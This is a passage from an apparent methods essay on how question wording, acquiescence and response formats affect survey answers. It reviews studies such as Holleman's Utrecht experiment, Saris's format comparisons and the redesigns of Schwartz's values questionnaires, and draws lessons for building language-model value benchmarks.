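Other work suggests that the choice between "forbid" and "allow" can also affect earlier stages of answering. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, analyzed how long people took to answer such questions about medical and ethical issues. They suggested that people need more certainty before they agree to a ban and may look for extra arguments first, which would affect retrieval. In *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, three Polish experiments with 655 participants, people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those who considered whether to forbid the thing judged the two sides' arguments more evenly, and changed their minds more, than those who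 considered whether to allow it. Survey respondents rarely get a set of arguments to read, so this does not refute Holleman, but it makes it unlikely that the choice of verb only ever affects how people report an opinion.

### Rejecting a strong statement

If people can reject both "allow" and "forbid", which are logical opposites, they can certainly reject two statements from opposite ends of a scale. For example, "I feel very secure" and "I do not feel secure at all" are both false for someone who feels somewhat secure. The table below shows how respondents to Q131 would answer each statement if they took it literally.

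| Answer to Q131 | "I feel very secure" | "I do not feel secure at all" |
|---|---|---|
| Very secure | Accept | Reject |
| Quite secure | Reject | Reject |
| Not very secure | Reject | Reject |
| Not at all secure | Reject | Accept |

A rejection therefore reveals little. If we counted everyone who rejected "I feel very secure" as insecure, 88% of American respondents in 2017 would be insecure, but if we counted everyone who rejected the other statement as secure, at least 65% would be secure. These groups overlap because most respondents rejected both statements.

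Kamoen and colleagues similarly warn that a reader who disagrees that a book is fascinating doesn't necessarily find it boring.

Adding degrees of agreement helps only partly. Somebody who strongly disagrees with "I feel very secure" may feel very insecure, or may feel quite secure but be certain that "very" is too strong. A milder statement, such as "I feel secure", separates secure from insecure people more clearly, but the answers still don't reliably show how secure or insecure they feel. Jiang and colleagues' full set of statements avoids the problem, because a model that doesn't choose "very secure" has to choose another description.

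### Positive, negative and two-sided wordings

"Forbid" is an unusually forceful word. Kamoen and colleagues tested more ordinary words in 12 split-ballot experiments with 1,619 people, all in Dutch. Participants read a text, such as an appeal to become an organ donor, and rated qualities such as how personal or clear it was. Some said how far they agreed with a positive statement ("the text is personal"), some with a negative one ("the text is impersonal"), and others placed the text on a scale between the two words.

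For five of the 13 word pairs, people rated the text more favorably when the statement used the negative word than when it used the positive one. The other eight pairs showed no reliable difference. For one of the five, "personal" and "impersonal", the average rating was 3.31 with the positive statement and 3.90 with the negative one, on a scale of roughly seven points where higher means more personal. Kamoen and colleagues estimated that 80% of similar studies of this pair would find a gap between −0.45 and 1.63 points, so a single study could easily find no difference or the reverse.

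The comparison between the positive statement and the two-sided scale is more relevant to benchmarks, because builders often turn a two-sided item into a positive claim. Ten of the 13 pairs showed no significant difference in the average rating. In the other three, people rated texts as more interesting with the positive statement, but more personal and more inviting with the two-sided scale. This is fairly reassuring, although with such variable data, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. The participants had also only just formed their opinions of the texts. Kamoen and colleagues call for the same test with more deeply rooted attitudes, which would presumably include values.

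Holleman and colleagues tested existing political opinions in a much larger experiment. During the 2014 local elections in the Dutch city of Utrecht, 31,112 people used an online tool that compares a voter's opinions with those of the parties. The researchers gave users either a positive or a negative version of 16 statements. For instance, some read that the most polluting cars should be "allowed in" the city center and others that they should be "banned from" it.

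The average rose from 3.03 to 3.08 with words that contain a hidden negative, such as "ban", on a five-point scale where higher means more favorable to the thing in question. It rose from 2.98 to 3.00 with an explicit "not" or "none". The direction matches the earlier experiments, but these average shifts are tiny, and the effect varied widely between statements. Holleman and colleagues estimated that, for 80% of statements with a hidden negative, it would lie between −0.59 and +0.69 points. A benchmark with many items might therefore have a sound overall average even though individual items are badly off. Such errors are less likely to cancel out in an average over only two or three items, as in the short PVQ.

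### Leaving out the other side

A statement usually presents one view, while many survey questions present two. Kamoen and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much this matters. In a 1982 review of earlier experiments, Molenaar concluded that people choose an alternative more often when it is offered alone than when it is offered with an opposing one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran a long series of wording experiments in the United States, concluded in 1981 that adding a phrase such as "or oppose" makes little or no difference.

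These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what information the extra words add. Someone who hears "Do you favor this law?" already knows that they can oppose it, but they may not have thought of a specific opposing view. For example, people can disagree with Arora and colleagues' sentence about competition, but nothing in it includes the view that competition might do harm.

*Empirical Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses* (Kinder and Nelson, 1990) used the 1989 pilot for the American National Election Study to compare questions that mentioned the competing arguments from public debate with "stripped" questions that left them out. Mentioning the arguments made it easier for people to express an opinion, but the resulting opinions were generally no more extreme or stable, and no more closely tied to the factors thought to shape them. *Experimental Tests of the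 Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) used the same pilot and found that the arguments changed the pattern of support on two of four issues. Leaving out the other side can therefore change the result, but not reliably enough for a researcher to predict which items it will affect.

### Welfare and assistance to the poor

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can matter more than any of these changes. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asks whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. The Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* reports that in 2010, about two-thirds of people asked about "assistance to the poor" said too little and only about one in ten said too much. Another group was asked about "welfare" instead. Over the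 survey's pooled years, support for spending is about 44 percentage points lower with that word. Changing "improving the nation's education system" to "education" changes support by only about four points.

The usual explanation is that the wording affects retrieval. "Welfare" reminds many Americans of waste and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" reminds them of need. But the terms also differ in meaning. Job training and free school meals assist the poor, yet not everyone would call them welfare. Some of the 44-point difference may therefore come from interpretation, because respondents were giving opinions about different things. The experiment cannot separate the effects of retrieval and interpretation.

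The effect of a word also depends on the rest of the question. YouGov asked half its respondents a set of questions about "government welfare" and the other half the same questions about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. The questions included some about what most recipients are like, and the alternative wording did not mention the poor. A benchmark builder therefore can't look up how far a word shifts answers and subtract that amount, but has to test the word in the new item, in the language and country the original data come from.

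### Questions and assertions

None of these experiments isolates the effect of grammar. Rugg asked a question in both conditions, and the voters in Utrecht read a statement in both. The psychologists Petty, Rennier and Cacioppo addressed the difference more directly in 1987, arguing that questions make people think harder about their answers than assertions do.

If they are right, people asked a question should retrieve more of what they believe, while people given a statement should rely more on whatever comes to mind first. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe the extreme case, in which people who neither know nor care much about an issue form an opinion from superficial cues. In the Utrecht experiment, Holleman and colleagues scored users on education and interest in politics, and the wording hardly mattered for those with the highest scores, which fits this account. But that difference between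 people doesn't establish that a question would have made the others think harder.

More thought also need not raise or lower the average answer. Someone who thinks longer about how secure they feel may remember a burglary or years without one. The hypothesis mainly predicts that answers to questions will better reflect a person's considered opinion, so a shift in the average would be weak evidence for or against it.

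To isolate the effect of grammar, a study would ask half its sample "Is it important to have time for your home life?" and give the other half "It is important to have time for your home life", with "yes" and "no" as the answers for both. Benchmark builders rarely change only the grammar. If people answered "I feel very secure these days" differently from Q131, the loss of Q131's graded answers would be a more likely cause than the change from question to statement.

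### Averages and correlations

A change of wording can shift the average answer without changing who scores higher than whom. Suppose that Y is a person's score on the original item and X is something else about them, such as trust in the police. If the new wording turns every score into a + bY, where a is any number and b is positive, then

correlation(a + bY, X) = correlation(Y, X)

The question and the statement would give different averages for how secure people feel, which would affect any comparison of that average with a model's. Both versions would still give the same result on whether people who feel secure also trust the police.

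Some evidence suggests that correlations survive changes in wording. Holleman's conclusion that "forbid" and "allow" questions are equally valid implies that both versions measure the same attitude. Rasinski (1989) found that the labels in the spending questions changed the averages, but found no consistent pattern in which kinds of people they affected more. In Kinder and Nelson's work, opinions were generally as closely tied to their presumed causes when people answered the stripped questions as when they answered the fuller ones.

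The Utrecht experiment is an exception. For statements with a hidden negative, the effect relative to the spread between statements was 0.39 among the least politically sophisticated users and 0.06 among the most sophisticated. These are shifts of about 0.15 and 0.02 points on the answer scale, so rewording changes the apparent gap in opinion between the groups by about 0.13 points. This change is small, but it is more than twice the average effect of the wording, and a researcher could mistake it for a real relation between education and opinion.

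Yes-or-no answers create a further problem, because a shift in the average can itself weaken a correlation. Imagine that Rugg had put both questions to the same people, that 25% would allow the speeches and 46% would not forbid them, and that everyone in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one. Both questions would then measure tolerance perfectly, with the dividing line in a different place. The correlation between the answers would still be only

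√[(0.25 × 0.54) ÷ (0.75 × 0.46)] ≈ 0.63

A modest correlation between an original item and its rewritten version does not prove that they measure different things. To find out whether they do, a researcher needs several items in each wording, or answer scales with enough steps to show where people stand between the extremes.

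## How much agreement with a statement comes from a habit of agreeing?

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It affects agree-disagree items, which are statements that the respondent accepts or rejects, often on a graded scale. It affects item-specific questions much less, because their answer options name degrees of the thing asked about. Q131 is item-specific, with answers that run from "very secure" to "not at all secure", and none of them amounts to saying yes. A researcher who turns it into "I feel very secure these days" and asks whether people agree adds a source of error that the original largely avoided.

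### Why people agree

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than a hundred studies have found acquiescence, a habit of agreeing. They describe three explanations, each with some support. The first is that some people are polite by temperament and prefer not to contradict anyone. The second is that some respondents assume the researcher believes the statement, and defer if they see the researcher as socially above them. The third is low effort. People considering a claim tend to look first for reasons to believe it, so respondents who stop thinking early are likely to agree.

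If people agree too readily out of politeness, the same people should do so in every survey. If they are deferring to an interviewer, the habit should weaken when nobody asks the questions in person, and if they are making little effort, it should depend on how long and dull the questionnaire is. *Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding* attributes acquiescence to the respondent, the situation and the culture together. Researchers can't assume that people in two countries acquiesce equally if culture matters.

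People may also acquiesce because they have no opinion. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, point out that a better question would not reveal an opinion these respondents don't have. They might choose an answer at random instead. An agree-disagree item at least pushes them all in the same direction, which gives the researcher a chance to detect and correct the error.

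### A simple model

Suppose that a share c of respondents agree regardless of content and the rest answer sincerely. Let t be the share who truly agree, and assume that the habitual agreers' own opinions, if they have any, are no different from other people's. Then

observed agreement = c + (1 − c)t

For a statement that means exactly the opposite, the share who truly agree is 1 − t, so observed agreement is c + (1 − c)(1 − t). Adding the two rates gives 1 + c, and therefore

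c = agreement with the statement + agreement with its opposite − 1

The table applies this to two countries where people hold identical opinions.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree regardless (c) | 5% | 20% |
| Truly agree (t) | 40% | 40% |
| Observed agreement with the statement | 43% | 52% |
| Observed agreement with its opposite | 62% | 68% |
| Sum of the two rates minus 100% | 5% | 20% |

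A researcher who asked only about the first statement would wrongly report a nine-point difference between the countries and majority support in country B. Responses to the second statement reveal the error, since people in country B appear to favor both sides.

If t is the share of people who hold a view and c is the share who agree with everything, the habit of agreeing inflates measured agreement by c(1 − t), so the inflation is greatest for statements that few people believe. If 2% of people hold a view and 5% agree with everything, measured agreement will be 6.9%, more than three times the true figure.

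Acquiescence can also distort the correlation between opinions. Suppose that, among sincere respondents, 40% agree with each of two statements but only 12% agree with both. If the opinions were unrelated, 16% would agree with both, so the correlation is negative (−0.17). If 5% of the whole sample agree with both statements out of habit, the correlation weakens to −0.09. If 20% do so, it becomes +0.10, and people who hold one view appear more likely to hold the other.

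Such reversals also occur in real data. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity (2026)* reports 160 tests with agree-disagree measures of dispositions such as populism, racism and sexism. Acquiescence severely distorted the size of some relations and gave others the wrong sign. The size of the acquiescence bias varied between samples and constructs, so a researcher can't use a value of c from one study to correct another.

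### How many people acquiesce?

The psychologist Jon Krosnick, who worked on both of Saris's comparisons, has put the average effect at about 10%. Individual estimates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

One approach is to compare an agree-disagree item with a question that offers a choice. HuffPost describes American experiments from the 1970s on whether men are better suited to politics than women. In three of them, 44.3% to 45.5% agreed with the statement that men are better suited, but only 32.5% to 38.3% chose that view from a list. The list also included the view that men and women are equally suited, which 62.6% of respondents chose in an earlier experiment. Some people may not have thought of that view when they read the statement alone, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to acquiescence.

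A statement and its negation provide a cleaner comparison. Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, correct an error in their 2023 article of the same name but stand by its main result, that acquiescence inflated estimates of such beliefs in the United States and China by up to 50%. In the 2023 study, they randomly gave some people a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others its denial. In the simple model, the share who endorse the claim minus the share who reject its denial equals c.

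The error was in the education data. A survey company had entered the code −3105 for 14 people whose education fitted none of its categories, and the analysis treated this as a real, extremely low level of education. Excluding those 14 of the 2,055 respondents reversed the relation, so that educated people appeared to acquiesce more, contrary to decades of earlier research.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, concluded that acquiescence had appeared to rise with education because of inattentive and fraudulent respondents, including people who falsely claimed postgraduate degrees. They put Hill and Roberts's original estimate of acquiescence at 14.7 percentage points, counting "not sure" as half an endorsement. When they repeated the experiment on the same online platform in August 2025, with some newer claims added, they got 11.7 points and again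 found more acquiescence among people who reported more education. On a higher-quality panel, the estimate was only 4.9 points and education made no difference. Excluding respondents who failed attention checks weakened the link with education on the first platform but did not remove it. An estimate of c therefore depends on who takes the survey and how carefully they answer, as well as on the wording.

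A Swedish experiment found almost no acquiescence, by a strict test. In *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, Wessman (2023) asked some members of a self-recruited panel how far they agreed with making the public sector smaller and, on a separate screen, with making it larger. Only one of 1,386 people agreed completely with both. Eight of 1,381 agreed completely with both of a pair of proposals about investing more or less in a multicultural society. But the test counts only people who chose the strongest form of agreement both times. It misses anyone who habitually ticks "partially agree", so these results don't establish that c, as the model defines it, was below 1%.

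### Separating an opinion from its format

Acquiescence is only one way in which an agree-disagree format can distort answers. To estimate the total distortion, Saris and colleagues used a multitrait-multimethod design, in which "traits" are opinions and "methods" are question formats. The researchers measure several opinions in several formats. If answers about different opinions resemble each other more when they share a format, the format must be contributing to them. The researchers describe each answer with two equations:

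answer = h × stable part + random error

stable part = v × opinion + m × format effect

With every component except the error on a standard scale, h² is the answer's reliability, or the share of its variation that is not random. Of the stable variation, v² comes from the opinion and m² = 1 − v² comes from the format. Saris and colleagues call v² "validity", but this is narrower than validity in the usual sense, because it does not establish that the opinion is the one the researcher meant to measure. They define the quality of an item as

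quality = h² × v²

Quality is the share of variation in the answers that comes from the opinion being measured. If an item has a reliability of 0.8 and its format accounts for a quarter of the stable variation, its quality is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Estimating these quantities normally requires asking each person about every opinion in three formats, which is tiresome and lets people repeat remembered answers. Saris and colleagues split the sample so that nobody had to answer the same item three times. Everyone in the European Social Survey answered the items in one format during the main interview, and about an hour later random groups answered them again in different formats. The researchers then combined the groups' answers to estimate the whole model.

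They ran four experiments, each with three items. The table gives the range of average quality across countries, leaving out one of the items about doctors.

| Topic | Countries | Item-specific | Agree-disagree or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors do | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
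| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The omitted item asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its item-specific version had a quality of only 0.21, probably because patients have no way of knowing the answer, whatever the question format.

Agree-disagree statements about the effects of immigration did worse with seven or eleven answer options than with five.

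The experiment about jobs contains the closest match to Q131. In the main interview, everyone with a job said how true it was that "My job is secure", from "not at all true" to "very true". Later, a random group of the same people said how secure their job was, from "not at all secure" to "very secure". Quality was 0.58 for the statement and 0.80 for the item-specific question. If the true correlation between job security and some perfectly measured outcome were 0.5, the measured correlation would be about 0.38 with the statement and about 0.45 with the question.

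A habit of agreeing does not explain this loss. The statement's validity (v²) was 0.98, so the format effect was very small, but its reliability was only 0.59, compared with 0.80 for the question. People answered less consistently when they had to translate "how secure" into "how true". Belgium was an exception. The statement did better there, with a quality of 0.88, compared with 0.52 for the question.

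In the other experiments, the format effect was larger. For the statements about what doctors "usually" do, the average figures imply that answers about two unrelated habits would correlate at about 0.21 only because the statements shared a format. Acquiescence would produce such a correlation, but so would stable differences in how people use the scale. Some people take "strongly" to mean that their position is extreme, and others take it to mean that they are certain of it. Saris and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

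A difference in meaning can also look like a format effect. In the first immigration experiment, the item-specific version asked how many people of various kinds the country should allow to come, from "many" to "none". The statements said it should allow "more". Someone who thinks the country already admits many people and should keep doing so could answer "many" and still disagree with "more". Because all three statements contain this word, the model's estimate of the agree-disagree format's effect would include this difference.

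Timing also mattered. The same item-specific questions scored 0.85 to 0.89 in the main interview and 0.76 or 0.77 an hour later. The later scores are the fairer comparison for the five-point agree-disagree versions, which people also answered later. Those versions scored about 0.5, which is still more than 0.25 lower. The evidence that these statements did worse is strong, but how much of the difference is due to acquiescence is unknown.

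### Does the switch to item-specific questions help?

The literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* concludes that item-specific scales provide better measurement. Four of the five works it cites for this have Saris, Revilla or Krosnick among their authors, so the five are not fully independent evidence.

Results from other researchers are less one-sided. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study to compare statements with item-specific questions about political efficacy, people's sense that they can understand and influence politics. The item-specific questions were as reliable and valid as the statements but no better, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either the statements did little harm or item-specific questions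 do not correct for acquiescence. Their study covers one construct in one country, but it directly tests the group that should have benefited most from item-specific questions.

*Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) is the most useful overview. It reviews 20 experiments, though not every experiment examined every outcome.

| Outcome | Favors item-specific | No consistent difference | Favors agree-disagree |
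|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Less acquiescence | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Less giving of the same answer down a list | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The count favours item-specific questions, and Dykema and colleagues recommend them for most purposes. But the count weights small and large experiments equally and doesn't reflect how big the differences were. For validity, the most common result was "no consistent difference". Researchers at the University of Wisconsin Survey Center, where several of the reviewers work, have called the evidence "more mixed than one might expect".

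The agree-disagree and item-specific versions of a question usually differ in more than one respect. Researchers at Ipsos (2023) point out that agree-disagree scales usually run between two opposites, while item-specific scales usually run from none of something to a lot of it. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes a self-description scale with four positive answers, from "completely" to "a little bit", and only one negative answer, "not at all". An agree-disagree scale has two negative answers. Putting every negative view in the lowest category can lower the average, so a lower average on the self-description scale doesn't necessarily mean that the agree-disagree statements inflated agreement.

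In Wessman's experiment, support for political proposals averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 with item-specific questions and 0.15 lower with agree-disagree statements, although a habit of agreeing should have raised the second average. The scoring probably explains the difference. People who wanted the public sector to stay the same size could choose a middle answer on the item-specific scale, worth 0.5. When asked how far they agreed with shrinking it, their natural answer was "do not agree at all", worth 0. The averages would therefore differ even if opinions were the same under both formats and everyone reported them accurately.

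Wessman also checked how strongly answers were related to variables they should be linked to. In two of six comparisons, the relation was significantly weaker with the agree-disagree version. For example, the slope linking views on the public sector to left-right ideology was 0.51 with the item-specific question and 0.45 with the statement. The item-specific questions' advantage is small, and layout may have contributed to it, because they appeared one to a screen while the statements appeared in a grid.

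Lists of statements have another disadvantage that matters for benchmarks. Dykema and colleagues report that people can memorize a repeated agree-disagree scale and answer with less thought as the list goes on. Item-specific options change with each question, so people read them more closely. Eye-tracking studies have found this extra attention, but it can also mean that the options are hard to use. In one interview study where people had to remember the options without seeing them, item-specific questions caused more trouble.

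### Reversing half of the items

The traditional remedy is a balanced scale. Agreement indicates more of the construct on half of its statements and less on the other half, which are reverse-keyed. The researcher reverses the scores on the reverse-keyed half, then averages all the items. Someone who agrees with everything therefore scores high on one half and low on the other.

In the simple model, the average of agreement with a statement and rejection of its opposite is

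balanced score = (1 − c)t + c/2

For the two countries in the earlier example, this gives 40.5% and 42%, so the false difference shrinks from nine points to one and a half. Some difference remains because balancing places people who agree with everything in the middle of the scale. As Saris and colleagues object, there is no reason to think they belong there. The error grows as the true figure moves away from 50%. If 12% of people in each country held a view, the balanced scores would be 13.9% in country A and 19.6% in country B.

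A researcher comparing whole groups can do better by estimating c from the pair of statements and dividing the share who reject the opposite statement by 1 − c. In country B, 32% reject it, and 32% ÷ 0.8 gives the correct 40%. The researcher still can't tell which individuals agreed out of habit, and the method relies on the two statements being exact opposites.

The easiest way to write the exact opposite of a statement is to add "not", but people often misread negated statements. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer cite a 1961 experiment in which people judged statements about numbers, such as "6 is not an even number". They made errors on 35% of the statements with "not" and 2% of those without. In a 1918 study, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer an affirmative question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with two. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer found in Dutch surveys that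 agree-disagree items with a negation were less reliable than those without one.

Avoiding the word "not" may not be enough to prevent the problems of negative wording. In the European experiment about doctors, the two statements that people could answer had a reliability of about 0.45 when they said that doctors "rarely" do something and 0.59 when they said "usually". However, *Accentuating the Negative* describes a 2004 Canadian experiment that gave negatively worded statements about political efficacy to a random half of the sample and positively worded ones to the other half. It found no evidence that the negative wording was a problem. A statement can express a complaint and still be easy to understand, so negative wording is probably most harmful when respondents have to work out what disagreeing with a denial means.

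Misreading also distorts the estimate of c. Suppose that 10% of people agree with everything and that 10% of the others overlook the "not". If 12% truly hold the original view, the estimate of c, which is the sum of the two agreement rates minus 1, comes to only about 3%. The researcher would conclude that acquiescence was negligible when its true rate was 10%. If most people held the view, the same misreading would make the estimate too high.

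### Turning Q131 into a statement

In 2017, 12% of Americans who answered Q131 felt very secure. If they had instead been asked whether they agreed with "I feel very secure these days", and one in ten agreed with everything while the rest took the statement literally, 20.8% would have agreed, almost half of them out of habit. The word "very" makes the distortion larger because it keeps true agreement low. With the milder "I feel secure", true agreement would be about 65% and observed agreement 68.7%.

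Some conversion procedures expose items to more error from a habit of agreeing than others. Jiang and colleagues' full set of statements avoids this error because choosing one of four descriptions does not involve agreeing or disagreeing. ValueBench's advice-seeking questions are still open to it, and its reversed ratings offset a general leaning towards "yes" only if a value has similar numbers of items in both directions.

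Comparisons with people also depend on the original survey's format. Respondents to Q131 had no statement to agree with. If a language model gets the statement version, any tendency to agree will affect only the model's answers, and there is no reason to expect that tendency to match people's. It is safest to give the model Q131's own four answer options.

Some WVS items, such as those about working mothers, are already statements, so the human answers to them contain some acquiescence, probably more in some countries than in others. An item-specific version might be a better question, but its answers would not be comparable with the published human data. Saris and colleagues advise against agree-disagree items, but they accept that a survey that has used them for years may have to keep them, because answers in a new format could not be compared with earlier ones.

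## What happened when values researchers changed their own questionnaires?

Values researchers have changed their own questionnaires several times, and these redesigns are the closest human precedent for what benchmark builders do. Some of the researchers' results changed, although they knew the theory behind each item and could ask people to answer both versions.

### From value words to portraits

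Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey of 1992, asks people to rate more than 50 abstract values, such as "pleasure", as "guiding principles in your life". Answers run from −1, for values the respondent opposes, to 7, with more steps at the top because people consider most values important.

Schwartz replaced the Schwartz Value Survey with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which describes people in short portraits, because people with little or no schooling struggled to rate abstract values. In the PVQ, "pleasure" became "It is important to him to do things that give him pleasure." His team simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

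The team then had to find out whether the portraits still measured the same ten values. Schwartz's theory arranges them in a circle, in the order power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security, with security next to power. Neighboring values serve similar goals, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and tradition, conflict. Researchers test the theory by mapping the items so that those with stronger correlations lie closer together, then checking the order of the values.

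Schwartz, Melech and colleagues reported in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values* (2001) that the PVQ produced structures similar to the theory's. Their samples included 3,210 South Africans, 5,867 Italians and 840 Ugandan girls. Schwartz later counted 31 samples from 18 countries, almost all of which showed the theory's circular structure. The redesign improved measurement among Black South Africans and the Ugandan girls, where a few values still overlapped, but much less than they had with the older questionnaire.

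A circle in the right order doesn't establish that the same people score high on both forms. For that, Schwartz compared the answers of Israeli students who had completed both. Correlations between the two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. Two noisy measures of the same thing will correlate imperfectly, and a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

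corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one form × reliability of the other)

For conformity, the reliabilities were 0.48 and 0.63, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.44 ÷ 0.55 = 0.80. The corrected correlation is about 1 for security and slightly above 1 for power. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the formula overcorrects for power, probably because the items for each value are deliberately varied.

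Hedonism did worst by this standard. Both forms measured it fairly reliably (0.79 and 0.76), but scores on the two forms correlated at only 0.50, or 0.65 after correction. Students' hedonism scores on the older form correlated almost as strongly (0.49) with their stimulation scores on the PVQ. The evidence that the two forms measure the same thing is therefore good for security but weaker for hedonism, even though the same theorist wrote both forms.

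Schwartz also compared the average importance of the ten values on the two forms. The averages correlated at 0.95 among the Israeli students, 0.99 among German students and 0.83 in Italy, where different people had answered the two forms a year apart. Some values still changed rank among the Israeli students. Benevolence replaced self-direction as the top value on the PVQ, and achievement fell from third on the older form to sixth.

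### Editing the portraits for a large survey

The European Social Survey had room for only 21 portraits, two for each value except universalism, which had three. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that the first factor analyses of this shortened version did not clearly separate the ten values.

The designers also added "very" to four of the portraits, including one about helping other people, because nearly everyone identified with the milder versions. The stronger wording spread the answers out, which is useful for finding differences between people. But it also means that the average answer depends partly on how extreme the designers made the portrait, so an average of 4.5 on the item about helping can't be read as an absolute level of benevolence.

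In a pilot with 444 people in Britain and the Netherlands, achievement ranked ninth out of ten values in both countries, though it had ranked between third and seventh in every earlier European sample. Schwartz suspected that the cause was the portrait "Being very successful is important to him. He likes to impress other people," which made ambition sound unattractive. In the revised portrait, the person hopes that others will recognize their achievements.

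Testing the circle did not reveal this problem. In both countries, the observed order was only 1.5 swaps of neighboring values away from the predicted one, and anything under five is clearly better than chance. The test relies on correlations, which stay the same if everyone's answer to an item drops by the same amount. So a benchmark builder who finds the expected structure in a model's answers can't conclude that the averages are right.

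The map had a gap between security and power, which Schwartz traced to ideas that the short version had left out, including national strength. This is why one of the two security portraits now describes someone who wants a strong state.

Experts advising the survey also objected that most portraits have two sentences, one about what is important to the person and one about what the person likes or wants. If a respondent wants an exciting life but dislikes taking risks, it is unclear which sentence they should answer. Schwartz replied that people found single sentences had too little detail to describe a real person.

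The survey team tested this by splitting three portraits into their two sentences and having about 200 Dutch people judge each half as well as the whole. After correction for measurement error, the halves correlated at 0.85, 0.91 and 0.95. The team accepted that the halves measured the same thing for practical purposes, although a formal test rejected the hypothesis that the correlations were perfect. At a correlation of 0.85, 28% of the variation in one half is unrelated to the other. The whole portraits were no more reliable or valid than the halves, so this small experiment gave no statistical reason to keep both sentences.

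### A new scale after eleven rounds

The survey nevertheless kept two-sentence portraits for more than twenty years. In the twelfth round, in 2025–26, it replaced them with a 20-item Human Values Scale that usually has one sentence per item. Sommer and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Respondents now fill in the questionnaire themselves, online or on paper, so shorter items help. The old scale also had separate versions for men and women, which would have made the paper questionnaire longer and left out non-binary people. Schwartz and others had meanwhile refined the theory to distinguish 19 values instead of ten, and the new scale can produce scores for either set.

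All the items now begin "It is important to this person". The answer options are the same, but some items have changed in substance as well as length. One of the old conformity portraits describes someone who believes that people should do what they're told and follow rules even when nobody is watching. The new item is "It is important to this person never to violate rules or regulations." The old portrait is mostly about how people in general should behave, whereas the new one is about the person's own conduct. Somebody who never breaks rules but doesn't mind if others do could reject the old portrait and identify with the new one.

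National survey teams reviewed the items, translators tried them out in five languages, and the survey was piloted in Bulgaria and Ireland. Researchers in Germany also interviewed 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian about how they understood the questions. Some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as the person they were before the war or the person they were now. The designers responded by adding "now" to the introduction, so respondents judge how much each person "is or is not like you now".

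These steps can show that people understand the new items, but not how scores on them relate to scores on the old ones. Sommer and colleagues describe no test that gave both versions to the same people, or one version to each random half of a sample. They rule out comparing old and new scores directly, but in November 2025 they expected the relative importance of the values to remain largely stable within and across countries. Nobody could check this before the new data arrived. The earlier redesign's results make their expectation plausible, though the Israeli and pilot results suggest that individual values could move several places in the ranking.

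### Ranking and rating

A bigger change is to alter what people do with the items. Respondents who rank values have to put some above others, while those who rate them judge each one separately and can call all of them very important.

Alwin and Krosnick compared ranking and rating in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), using an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, describes the procedure. Parents considered 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. One group of 655 picked the three most desirable and the three least desirable, then the best and worst of these. Another 318 rated every quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

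The average order of the qualities was almost the same in both formats, with a rank correlation of 0.966, and honesty came first in both. Either format would have shown a researcher which qualities American parents valued most.

How the qualities appeared to relate to each other depended on the format. The rankings fitted a single scale with self-direction at one end and conformity at the other, so parents who placed more value on one placed less on the other. The ratings produced separate factors for self-direction and conformity, with a correlation of +0.68, and parents who rated curiosity highly tended to rate obedience highly too.

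Neither result can be taken at face value. Some people give high ratings to everything, which pushes all the correlations up. Rankings push them down, because a quality can only rise if another falls. If k scores always add up to the same total and vary equally, then

average correlation between them = −1 ÷ (k − 1)

Ranking makes the average correlation between items negative, even if people choose at random. It is only −0.08 with 13 qualities, but −0.33 with the four goals in Inglehart's short list. Critics of his postmaterialism index have objected to this for decades. Hino and Imai (2008) quote the political scientist van Deth, who concluded from a Dutch election study that researchers should prefer ratings to rankings unless someone found a way to deal with the problem.

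The formats also led to different conclusions about which parents valued self-direction. To compare the formats, the researchers calculated how strongly the ratings favored self-direction over conformity. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings. Education mattered in both, but occupation, race and being Protestant had significant effects only in the rankings. Protestants appeared to value self-direction less than the comparison group in the rankings and more in the ratings, but the difference in the ratings could easily have been due to chance.

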